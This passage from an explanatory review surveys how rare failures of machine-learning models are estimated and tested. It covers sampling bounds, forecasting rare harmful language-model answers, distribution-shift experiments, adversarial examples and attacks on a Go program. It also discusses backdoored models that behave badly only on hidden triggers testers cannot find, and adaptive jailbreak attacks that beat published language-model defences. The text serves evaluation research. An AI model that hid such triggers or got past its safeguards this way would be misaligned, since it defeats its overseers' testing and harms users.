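For ordinary programs, reading the code can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, combine proofs about whole groups of inputs with random sampling of the rest. In their example, a safety monitor receives mostly small numbers, and an automatic solver proves that it behaves correctly on every input below 50. These make up 99.43% of its inputs, so only the other 0.57% need sampling. If 2,000 random tests within that remainder all passed, the upper limit on the overall failure rate would be 0.15% of 0.57%, or about one failure in 117,000 inputs. On programs whose rare failures were concentrated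 in particular regions, the combined method needed up to 100 times fewer runs than sampling alone. But it requires a known input distribution, and it divides up the inputs using the program's branches, while a trained network has no comparable branches that a tester can read.

### When failures are rarer in testing than in use

Testers may almost never drive a car in snow, even though one of its owners drives mostly on snowy roads. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how wrong a tester can be in such a case. The argument compares a safe model with one that gives the same outputs except on certain trigger inputs, such as snowy roads, where it does harm. The calculation depends on four quantities.

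- ε is the largest possible share of trigger inputs in the test distribution.
- δ is the smallest possible share of trigger inputs in use.
- L is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- m is the number of tests.

The tester draws m inputs at random from the test distribution, sees the outputs and has to estimate the average harm the model will do in use. The proof has four steps.

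1. Each test input misses the triggers with probability at least 1 − ε, so all m of them miss with probability at least (1 − ε)^m.
2. If they all miss, the outputs are the same for both models. The tester can do no better than toss a coin to decide which model it is.
3. The average harm in use differs between the models by at least δL. An estimate closer to the wrong model's value is therefore off by at least half of that, or δL/2.
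4. If the two models are equally likely, the tester's expected error is at least ½ × δL/2 × (1 − ε)^m. For at least one of the models, the expected error must therefore be at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

For example, suppose triggers make up one in 100,000 test inputs but one in ten inputs in use, and the unsafe model does maximum harm on every trigger and none otherwise. If the tester runs 2,000 tests, (1 − 0.00001)^2000 is about 0.98, and the bound is 0.1/4 × 0.98, or about 0.025. The true average harm is 0 for the safe model and 0.1 for the unsafe one. For at least one of them, the tester's estimate will be off by an average of at least about 0.025, however they analyse the outputs.

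The rule of three still holds here. After 2,000 tests without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate in the test distribution. The unsafe model's failure rate is only 0.001% in that distribution, but 10% in use. The tester would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger.

### How far the theorem reaches

This bound applies to a passive tester, who only uses inputs drawn from the test distribution. Testers can also choose inputs to cover conditions they think of, such as snow.

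Srivastava has a separate theorem for adaptive testers, who choose each input based on earlier answers. Its construction uses a random formula to place the triggers so that any input the tester picks is a trigger with probability ε, regardless of the earlier answers. The chance of finding a trigger in m tests is then at most mε, and the bound on the error becomes (εL/4)(1 − mε).

In the example above, this is about 0.0000025, ten thousand times smaller than the passive bound, because triggers scattered in this way are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. A hidden failure rate of one in 100,000 is still serious for a model used a billion times a day, since it means 10,000 failures daily. But the theorem does not show that an adaptive tester will miss a failure that is common in use.

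Srivastava gets the larger gap for adaptive testers by using a trapdoor function from cryptography, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Suppose each input has two parts, and the model does harm only when applying the function to the second part gives the first. Two random parts almost never match. Someone with the key can find a matching second part for any first part, so every input in use could trigger harm, but a tester without the key has no practical way to find such an input.

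This result depends on the existence of trapdoor functions, which most cryptographers believe in but nobody has proved. The tester must also be unable to compute the function, because otherwise they could choose a second part and calculate the first part that matches it. Somebody also has to supply the matching inputs when the model is in use. The construction describes a deliberately planted back door well, but not an accidental weakness with snow. Srivastava acknowledges that the theorems concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way.

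Srivastava also argues that white-box testing, which examines a model's internals as well as its outputs, avoids these limits. In the theorem, the tester has a probe, a detector that reads the internals and flags when the model is responding to a trigger. The probe's quality γ is the share of triggers it catches, plus the share of other inputs it correctly passes, minus 1. To estimate the average harm to within r, with a probability of error of at most η, it is enough to have

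(18 / (γ²r²)) × ln(12/η)

samples from the test distribution and the same number from the distribution in use. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, an r of 0.05 and an η of 0.05, this comes to about 62,000 of each.

However, only the white-box tester in this framework may sample inputs from the distribution in use. A black-box tester with the same access could run the model on those inputs and average the harm. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 samples would give the same accuracy, so the white-box tester's advantage comes at least partly from access to this distribution. The theorem also relies on the test samples to measure how much harm the model does on triggers, but in the example, 62,000 test inputs would contain fewer than one trigger on average. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that examining a model's internals helps testers find rare failures,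 though it may well help.

### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

Direct sampling records only whether each output was a failure. A language model usually chooses its words at random, and its developer can also read the probabilities it uses. A request that is refused in every test may still have a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the request's elicitation probability and uses it to forecast failures that the tests never produced.

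The method has three steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test request, and convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of requests scoring at least ψ) = aψ + b.
3. To forecast the riskiest of n requests, extend the line to the score that only a share 1/n of requests would reach.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the riskiest 1 in 100 requests have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10^−6. The tenfold increase in the number of requests has multiplied the exponent by three quarters, from −8 to −6. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase does the same, so the forecast is 10^−4.5, or about 1 in 32,000, for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 requests and about 1 in 2,400 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000.

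Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the tail follows such a line for a broad class of distributions. Jones and colleagues could not prove that elicitation probabilities belong to this class, but they argued for it by analogy with other regularities in language models and then checked the forecasts.

For the main check, they chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and pathogens and had a language model write 100,000 requests for each. For every request, they measured the probability that four now-old Anthropic models would give a particular harmful answer. This let them make a forecast from a small sample and compare it with the true maximum in a much larger one. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

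Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten of the actual value, and 34% were too low. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

These forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were off by less than one power of ten, the rest must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so a large ratio often meant only a small absolute error. But a developer deciding whether to release a model would want to know whether their forecast is one of the very inaccurate ones.

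Checking for one exact harmful answer also misses other wordings that give the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled hundreds of answers to each request and searched them for a key term. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which no test request had an elicitation probability above one half but some later request did.

Requests that each look safe can also carry a high combined risk. If each of 100,000 requests independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too, again more accurately than the bell-curve method did.

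All these forecasts assume that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they note that attackers may change their requests in response to the model. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand. Going from a thousand tests to a billion uses requires a factor of a million, and nobody can check that extrapolation in advance by brute force.

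### Making a failure common and extrapolating back

Researchers can also study a rare failure by altering the model so that the failure becomes common, measuring how often the altered model fails, and using the result to estimate the original model's failure rate. Reichherzer and colleagues developed one such method, ALE ("amplify, locate, estimate"). It estimates how often a model makes a specified mistake on a given prompt or set of prompts, which is a narrower question than the one Jones and colleagues addressed.

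The running example compares Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, with a version fine-tuned (trained further) to write safer code. The task is to write code that compares two secret tokens (strings that work like passwords). A plain equality check is a security flaw because its timing can leak information about the secret. A sample of 2,000 runs from either model typically contains no such mistake. Direct sampling would need a few hundred thousand runs to measure both models' failure rates and show whether the fine-tuning helped.

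**Amplify.** Fine-tuning changes the probability of each possible next word. ALE reverses this change and then exaggerates the reversal:

ln p_α = ln p_original + α(ln p_original − ln p_tuned) − ln Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Larger values continue in the same direction, towards a model that makes the mistake often.

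The logarithm of the failure rate tends to rise in a straight line with α, then level off as failures become very common. ALE locates a point near the top of the straight part by measuring how far the amplified model's outputs have moved from the original model's, so nobody has to judge any outputs at this stage.

ALE generates about 1,000 answers at the chosen point, and a judge counts the failures. ALE also uses the probabilities of the words in those failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate changes with α, which gives the slope of the line. One batch is therefore enough to extrapolate back to both models.

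In the example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at α = 4.5, or about 12%. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away. If the slope were 1.5, its failure rate would be 0.12 × e^(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 3 in 100,000, but if the slope were 1.7, it would be about 1 in 100,000. A modest error in the slope therefore changes the estimate by a factor of three, and a bend in the line could do the same.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's estimates with large direct counts for 41 targets, each pairing a model version with a particular mistake. Twenty-nine targets involved single expressions and 12 involved whole functions. For 37 targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count, at failure rates down to about 10^−5. Among the functions, one estimate was too low by a factor of about eight and another was too high by a factor of five. Direct sampling on the same budget would have found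 much less. In a wider set of 49 targets, 1,024 ordinary runs produced no failures for 30 of them.

Importance sampling also uses the amplified failures, but without assuming a straight line. It weights each failure by its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the amplified model. This was often more accurate when the two models made the same mistakes, but the amplified model may rarely make the target's mistakes. For one function, none of the programs in the target's failures appeared among the amplified ones. Importance sampling gave an estimate 77 times too low, while the straight line's was 31% too high. A tester would not know about this mismatch without the large direct count that the method is meant to replace.

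Reichherzer and colleagues describe two other recent estimators. One fits its line through several batches of judged answers, and the other alters the network's internal activity to make the failure common. When they gave the first the same number of judged answers as ALE, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.35 for ALE.

The results come from one small model and short pieces of code. All 41 targets also had at least five failures in the direct counts, so the results show how ALE performs where brute force is still possible. It is unknown whether the line stays straight at a rate of one in a billion. The results also depend on the judge. For two targets, every failure in the direct count came from code that used the safe function but mishandled an error, so it failed the security test without showing the vulnerability the test was designed to detect.

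ALE needs two versions of the model and the full word probabilities from both. Developers have these, and so does anyone studying open models that come in two suitable versions. Outside testers who can only send requests to a company's model do not have them.

Both methods also need someone to decide in advance which failure to look for. Jones and colleagues had to specify a harmful answer or a key term, and ALE needs a rule for recognising the mistake and a fine-tuning step that made it rarer. Direct sampling is less efficient, but a person reading 2,000 ordinary outputs may notice a failure nobody had thought of, if it is common enough to appear among them.

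## Experiments with new test sets and retrained models

When a model passes every test, the result puts an upper bound on its failure rate only for the distribution the test inputs came from. Researchers have used two kinds of experiment to find out how differently a model can behave on other inputs. In one, they test a trained model on a new test set. In the other, they retrain the model with the same data and method but a different random seed, a number that determines such things as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and check whether the retrained copies behave alike.

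### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

ImageNet's creators gathered photographs from sites such as Flickr and paid online workers to select those that showed a named object. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated this process as closely as they could, assembling 10,000 new test images from Flickr photographs of a similar period. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on the original test set, with the best model falling from 83% to 72%.

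Chance cannot explain the drop, because sampling error with 10,000 images is only about one point either way. A more worrying possibility was that researchers had spent years choosing whichever models scored best on the old test set, so that part of their progress applied only to those particular images. In that case, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and their scores lay close to a straight line:

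new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scored 70% on the old test would score about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score about 68.6%. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. This shows that the progress was real, though it does not rule out a loss that affects every model equally.

Recht and colleagues suspected that their new images were slightly harder than the originals. They had recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the named object. When they built another test set from the images with the highest selection frequencies, accuracy was about two points higher than on the original test. Accuracy differed by 14 points between the two new sets, although both contained correctly labelled Flickr photographs.

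They had tried to avoid this problem by matching the selection frequencies of the old and new images, but the matching was subtly flawed. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explain the flaw with coins. Suppose the coins in one pile always land heads and those in another are fair. If we flip each fair coin ten times and keep those that land heads every time, their record matches that of the rigged coins, but they will land heads only half the time in future. Similarly, some ambiguous photographs had high selection frequencies only because the ten or so workers who saw them happened to agree.

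Engstrom and colleagues showed every image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although earlier measurements had put the new ones slightly higher. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points of average accuracy loss remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from images that people also found less clear. The models generalised to a faithful copy of their test set better than it first seemed, but their accuracy still depended heavily on how carefully the photographs had been selected for clarity.

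### Corrupted and distorted images

Researchers can also damage existing test images in controlled ways. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet, including noise, blur, snow and pixelation, each at five strengths. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, measures average performance over these corruptions and does not search for the worst case.

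Each model's score for a corruption was its total error over five strengths of that corruption, divided by the total for AlexNet, a network from 2012. ResNet-50, a later network, made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, but on average only about 23% fewer on corrupted ones. Over several years, networks had become more accurate without becoming much less sensitive to corruption.

Newer models do much better on ImageNet-C, but their scores have become hard to interpret. ImageNet's photographs contain little artificial noise or blur, whereas many recent models were trained on huge collections of web images, such as LAION, that contain plenty of both. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated photographs, and another covers much of it with stickers.

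Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and sorted it into one of 16 classes. The best models roughly matched the best people on three of the six distortions and clearly beat them on the other three. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on tests of this kind. This is strong evidence of progress, although Li and colleagues picked the best model separately for each condition, so it's possible that no single model did as well as the comparison suggests.

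One large network still scored only 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on images with stickers, compared with 99.8% on clean images. After further training on images with the same distortions, its scores rose to 80.6% and 67.4%, so the distorted images still contained much of the information it needed. The models and the people also tended to misclassify different images, so a person's judgment that an image is easy may be a poor guide to whether a model will classify it correctly.

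### Recent tests of vision and language models

*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) automatically generates images of ordinary objects in unusual scenes, which fall between slight damage and extreme distortion. The method starts with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly", and a language model proposes additions to it. A filter discards captions that read unnaturally, an image generator draws the rest, and an object detector checks that the dragonfly is still visible. The program keeps the remaining image that is hardest for a stand-in model, then adds another detail. After three rounds, the dragonfly might be perched on a porcelain teacup in front of a blurred pond, with tiny planets orbiting it.

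Accuracy fell by about 45% on image classification and by about 23% when vision-language models answered questions about pictures. For classification, the program had chosen images that were hard for ResNet-50, but stronger networks with different designs and training data also did poorly on them, so current models evidently share some weaknesses. The figures do not estimate how often a model will fail on ordinary photographs, because the program was designed to keep difficult images. The detector is also a neural network, so some of the labels may be wrong.

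Researchers can run a similar experiment on models that read text by rewording a known problem or changing its numbers. A model that has learned to solve a kind of arithmetic problem should still solve it when the problem has nine apples instead of seven. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of vision-language models, describes tests that edit the quantities in a chart or swap the colours of two objects. Models often repeat their original answer even though the correct answer has changed. According to the survey, benchmarks also rarely vary the wording of their questions systematically, which makes it hard to tell whether a model with a good score would still do well if the questions were naturally paraphrased.

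Many tests of vision-language models only degrade the image. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) notes that these tests mainly measure perception, not whether a model's reasoning stays reliable when the image contains meaningful but misleading content.

The gap between models and people has narrowed a great deal for blur, noise and other common kinds of image damage, and the best models now match people on some more unusual distortions. The gap remains wide on scenes chosen to be difficult.

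### Retraining with a different random seed

When a model is less accurate on a new test set, the training data may have lacked what the model needed, or the data may have allowed several solutions and training happened to find a poor one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues looked for the second cause in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They called a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that are about equally accurate on the ordinary test set but behave differently elsewhere.

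They illustrated the idea with a standard model of an epidemic, in which each infected person initially infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early in the outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. If the rate is 0.2 a day, the counts fit both a disease with β = 1.2 and D = 1 and one with β = 0.25 and D = 20. But at the peak, about 1.5% of the population would be infected at once in the first case and about 48% in the second. A program that fits the model to early case counts may produce either forecast, depending on its starting value of D.

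D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of networks. In most groups, the networks differed only in their random seeds, but for the image network BiT, they also varied how they set the starting weights for fine-tuning, and for the kidney task, they also varied one component of the network. They compared how much the networks in each group differed on the ordinary test set and on stress tests, which probe behaviour that matters for a particular use.

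| Task | Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated images: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Photographs, BiT (larger, with far more training data) | 30 | 86.2% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | Altered contrast: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Similarity of sentences, BERT | 100 | Correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings | Reliance on gender stereotypes: 0.3 to 0.7 |
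| Meaning of pronouns, BERT | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy | Reliance on gender stereotypes: 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Kidney injury from hospital records | 15 | Score of 34.6 to 36.6 | Lower scores, spread more widely |

In the two photograph experiments, the choice of seed had a clear but limited effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNet-50 models should be about 11 points apart on pixelated images and about half a point apart on ordinary ones. But pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points. Most of that drop was common to all 50 models, so a better seed would have recovered only a small part of it.

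The language results depended more on the seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model with 340 million weights, from scratch five times and then fine-tuned each copy 20 times for each task. In one stress test, the models rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". For each profession, the difference between the two ratings shows which gender the model associates with it. D'Amour and colleagues compared these differences with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation was 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others, though all did the main task about equally well.

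Choosing the most accurate model would not have reduced reliance on stereotypes much. The rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and this reliance was only 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. Other stress tests of the same BERT models added spelling mistakes, negations and irrelevant phrases to a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Results on most pairs of these tests were only weakly related, so doing well on one did not reliably predict the result of another.

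The medical evidence is more mixed. Ten networks trained to detect eye disease in retinal photographs varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test set, and this difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Ten networks that classified skin conditions seemed to vary more within some skin types. However, only one of the four types tested showed more variation than random sampling would readily explain, and the researchers described this result as exploratory.

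The kidney models learned from about 700,000 patients' records. Doctors tend to order extra blood tests for patients they are worried about, so the time and number of tests can indicate the diagnosis. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times and removed tests not directly relevant. Two models that differed only in their random seeds then each changed many decisions, but the changes were mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test.

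These experiments probably understate how much equally accurate models can differ, because changing the seed is one of the smallest changes a developer can make. However, BERT is far smaller than current language models, and the differences may not be the same size in them. Repeating the whole experiment on a current model would mean paying for several full training runs.

A stress test result may therefore apply only to the copy of the model that was tested. A developer who retrains a model needs to repeat the stress tests, even if the data, design and ordinary test score are unchanged.

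### Shortcuts that the test set shares

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but is not reliably connected to the task. D'Amour and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous.

Suppose that half of the lesions are cancerous, and that doctors have marked 80% of those in ink but only 10% of the harmless ones. A model that labels a lesion cancerous only when there is ink in the photograph classifies 85% of the lesions correctly. If the developers set aside some of the same photographs as a test set, the model will score about the same on it. But in a clinic that photographs patients before a doctor examines them, there is no ink, and the model misses every cancer.

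In this example, the ink reflects the doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that is not in the photograph. Even an excellent model would therefore score higher on this test set by using the ink as a shortcut. Retraining with another seed would not solve the problem. The developers would have to remove the ink or collect photographs without it.

Sometimes the data don't rule out a shortcut. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give the example of photographs in which birds appear in natural settings and cars in cities. A model can label these photographs correctly by recognising either the bird or the trees behind it. A photograph of a bird in a street would distinguish between the two methods, but the data may not contain one. The developers know that "bird" refers to the animal, but they have not put that knowledge into the data.

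Teney and colleagues developed a way to expose this ambiguity by training several models together and penalising any two whose answers depend on the same small changes to the image. If the models still do well on the ordinary test, the data support more than one way of doing the task. Accuracy on that test is not enough to choose between them without further assumptions, so someone has to use extra information, such as images from the new setting or an expert's judgement.

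### Does robustness rise with ordinary accuracy?

These failures might matter less if developers could make models more robust simply by making them more accurate. The straight line in the ImageNet experiment supports this hope. Recht and colleagues offered a simple model that would produce such a pattern, though they did not claim that it was the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties themselves follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

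accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

With σ = 1 and μ = 0, a classifier with a skill of 1.4 scores about 84%, and one with a skill of 0.7 scores about 69%. If a new test set raises μ to 0.5, they score about 74% and 56%. The more skilful classifier still scores higher, and its score falls by less.

Results from larger models and broader data also support the optimists. BiT's developers trained it on 300 million images before fine-tuning it on ImageNet. In the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, it scored 52% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions, compared with 26% for ResNet-50. BiT is also a larger network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reported record results on ImageNet, ObjectNet and a set of sketches, using models trained on a very large collection of social media images.

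But this relationship describes an average over the models and shifts that researchers have tried. The simple model, which gives each classifier one level of skill and each image one level of difficulty, cannot explain why 50 copies of ResNet-50 with almost the same ordinary accuracy differed so much on pixelated images. The relationship can also weaken when the shift is less familiar. Li and colleagues compared nine models trained on LAION images and found that the models' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points on the new distortions but only about 10 on other common robustness tests.

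Gains on one kind of test can also come with losses on another. In *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, Spratling (2023) tested networks on clean, corrupted and adversarial images, and on images that belonged to none of their classes. Even networks considered robust did badly on some of these tests. Spratling notes that the aims can conflict. For example, a classifier that tolerates large changes in an object's appearance may be more likely to label an unknown object with confidence.

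### Robustness or familiarity?

Broader training data might help by teaching a model more general features, which also work on kinds of images it has never seen. Or it might help simply by including more of the kinds of images that appear in robustness tests.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) separated these explanations for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP's web training data contained millions of drawings and paintings. Many people had nonetheless taken the unusually good results of earlier versions on such images as evidence that CLIP could generalise to new styles.

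Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled thousands of images by hand and used them to train classifiers to separate photographs from drawings and paintings. They then trained one copy of CLIP on 57 million images that were almost all photographs, and another on 57 million images picked at random from the same web collection. The two copies were about equally accurate on new photographs, at 40% and 37%. On drawings and paintings, the copy trained on photographs scored 18%, and the copy trained on the random sample scored 40%.

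The data sets were the same size, so most of the advantage on drawings and paintings came from training on similar images. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that collecting more photographs would not have closed the gap. However, the experiment stopped at 57 million images and covered only one kind of shift.

Some learning also transferred between styles. A model that had seen more photographs needed far fewer drawings and paintings to reach a given accuracy on them, so it had probably learned some features useful for both. The results of Li and colleagues also suggest that familiarity is not the whole explanation, because the best models coped with distortions they had probably never seen in training.

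Robustness depends on the training method as well as the data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) tested models that control robots from camera images. Its new method completed 69.1% of tasks under four kinds of visual change, 11.4 percentage points more than the strongest existing model. A comparison model trained on the same artificially altered images with the usual training objective did worse under all four.

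If developers know which conditions a model will meet, training it on those conditions is a good solution. A model trained on plenty of snowy roads may drive well in snow, but its success there is weak evidence about how it will handle conditions that nobody thought to include. Testing for those requires inputs unlike anything in the training data, which are hard to obtain when developers train on much of the public web. Li and colleagues therefore ask developers not to train on LAION-C.

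## Experiments that choose test inputs by search or by coverage

A test set shows how a model behaves on inputs that somebody happened to collect. Testers can instead use a program to choose inputs. Some programs search for inputs on which the model fails. Others borrow the idea of coverage from ordinary software testing and try to measure how much of the model's behaviour the tests have exercised, so that testers know when they have tested enough.

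### How tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In an example from Kohli and colleagues, a classifier is more than 99% confident that a photograph shows a three-toed sloth. Adding a little carefully calculated noise makes it more than 99% confident that the photograph shows a race car, although no pixel value changes by more than 0.0078 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

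A linear classifier shows how this is possible. It treats an image as a list of d numbers, x₁ to x_d, and computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

where the weights w and the constant b come from training. It answers "sloth" if the score is positive and "race car" if it is negative. Suppose a tester may change each number by at most ε. To lower the score as far as possible, the tester lowers every number that has a positive weight by ε and raises every number that has a negative weight by ε. The total drop is

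ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and the score is 5, which the usual conversion turns into 99.3% confidence in "sloth". Changing one number by ε = 0.0078 moves the score by only 0.000078, but changing every number by that amount, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by about 11.7. The new score is −6.7, which converts to 99.9% confidence in "race car".

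Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. Its typical effect is about 0.03 here, since it is proportional to √d instead of d, so a tester could add random noise to this photograph for years without seeing a mistake.

A deep network behaves roughly like a linear classifier over a small enough range of inputs. The tester can compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the network's error would rise with each number in the image. Training uses a similar calculation to adjust the weights, but the tester keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. The search takes a small step in the direction that increases the error, recomputes the gradient and repeats, keeping each number within ε of its original value. Researchers have several explanations for why trained networks are so sensitive to these changes, but the search does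 not depend on any of them.

### When a search finds nothing

A single adversarial example proves that a model breaks its specification, but a search that finds none is much weaker evidence that the model meets it, because the search may have been poor. Kohli and colleagues reported in 2019 that many models that looked robust against weak searches had "essentially 0%" accuracy against stronger ones.

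Some defences hide failures from the search without removing them. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds every pixel value before the image enters the network. A very small change to a pixel now usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the search cannot use it to choose a direction. Larger changes within the permitted range may still cause a mistake. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine recently published defences and found that seven relied on effects of this kind. By adapting their searches to each of the seven, they broke six completely and one partially.

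The most successful defence has been adversarial training. At each step, the training program searches for the permitted change to each image that raises the error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images. This takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, and it may not protect against kinds of change the search did not include.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares such models using a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, its best-known test allows each pixel value to change by about 0.03. Bartoldson and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a network that classified about 94% of unaltered images correctly and about 74% under attack. The network that Schmidt and colleagues had tested six years earlier classified 47% correctly under attack.

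Bartoldson and colleagues projected that accuracy under attack would plateau near 90% as models and datasets grew. They estimated that people would also score about 90% on the attacked images, because some of the changes alter what a tiny picture appears to show. Part of the remaining gap may therefore be a fault in the test. The 74% accuracy under attack is also an upper estimate, since a stronger search could lower it. Only a mathematical proof can rule out every failure within the permitted range of changes.

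### Searching among ordinary situations

Searches can also find failures that involve no attacker. Kohli and colleagues tested agents, programs that learn by trial and error to act in a simulated world. One of their methods repeatedly adjusted an agent's surroundings to make its score as low as possible. Another trained a separate model on the agent's past failures to predict which situations were dangerous, then concentrated the tests on those situations. Within minutes, these methods found failures that random testing would have taken days to find or would have missed.

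On average, one set of agents found the goal in a three-dimensional maze as well as people did. Random sampling almost never produced a maze on which the agents usually failed, but the search found such mazes. The agents kept failing after the researchers removed many of the walls, which left mazes that looked very easy. A tester who assumed that simple mazes were safe would not have checked them.

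A search does not show how often such failures occur. The difficult maze might be one in ten thousand or one in a trillion, and the search result would look the same. Someone deciding whether to use the agent needs random sampling to estimate how often it fails, as well as a search to find what its failures look like.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo, an open-source program that learned the board game Go mainly by playing against itself, is stronger than any human champion. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

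The attacking program won by leading KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then gradually surrounding it, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo failed to defend the ring until it was too late. People can learn the same strategy. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo without any help from a computer.

An obvious remedy is to train the program on the positions in which it was beaten. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this and two other defences. Some worked against the known attacks, but the researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program.

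| Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Extra training on hand-made positions that contain the ring pattern | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of network, called a vision transformer | 78% |

Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring pattern. The extra training had taught the programs to handle particular examples of the pattern, but not the pattern in general.

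A vague specification or a shortage of data can't easily explain these results, because the rules of Go define exactly who has won and KataGo could generate as many training games as its developers could pay for. But the attackers could practise against a fixed opponent for as long as they needed, and ordinary opponents seldom play the way the attackers did. KataGo remains far stronger than people in normal games, but its average strength was poor evidence about its worst games.

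In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 published defences meant to stop people from making a language model break its rules. Most of the original evaluations had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the researchers adapted their searches to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A model that resists a fixed list of harmful requests may therefore still fail on similar ones.

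### Neuron coverage

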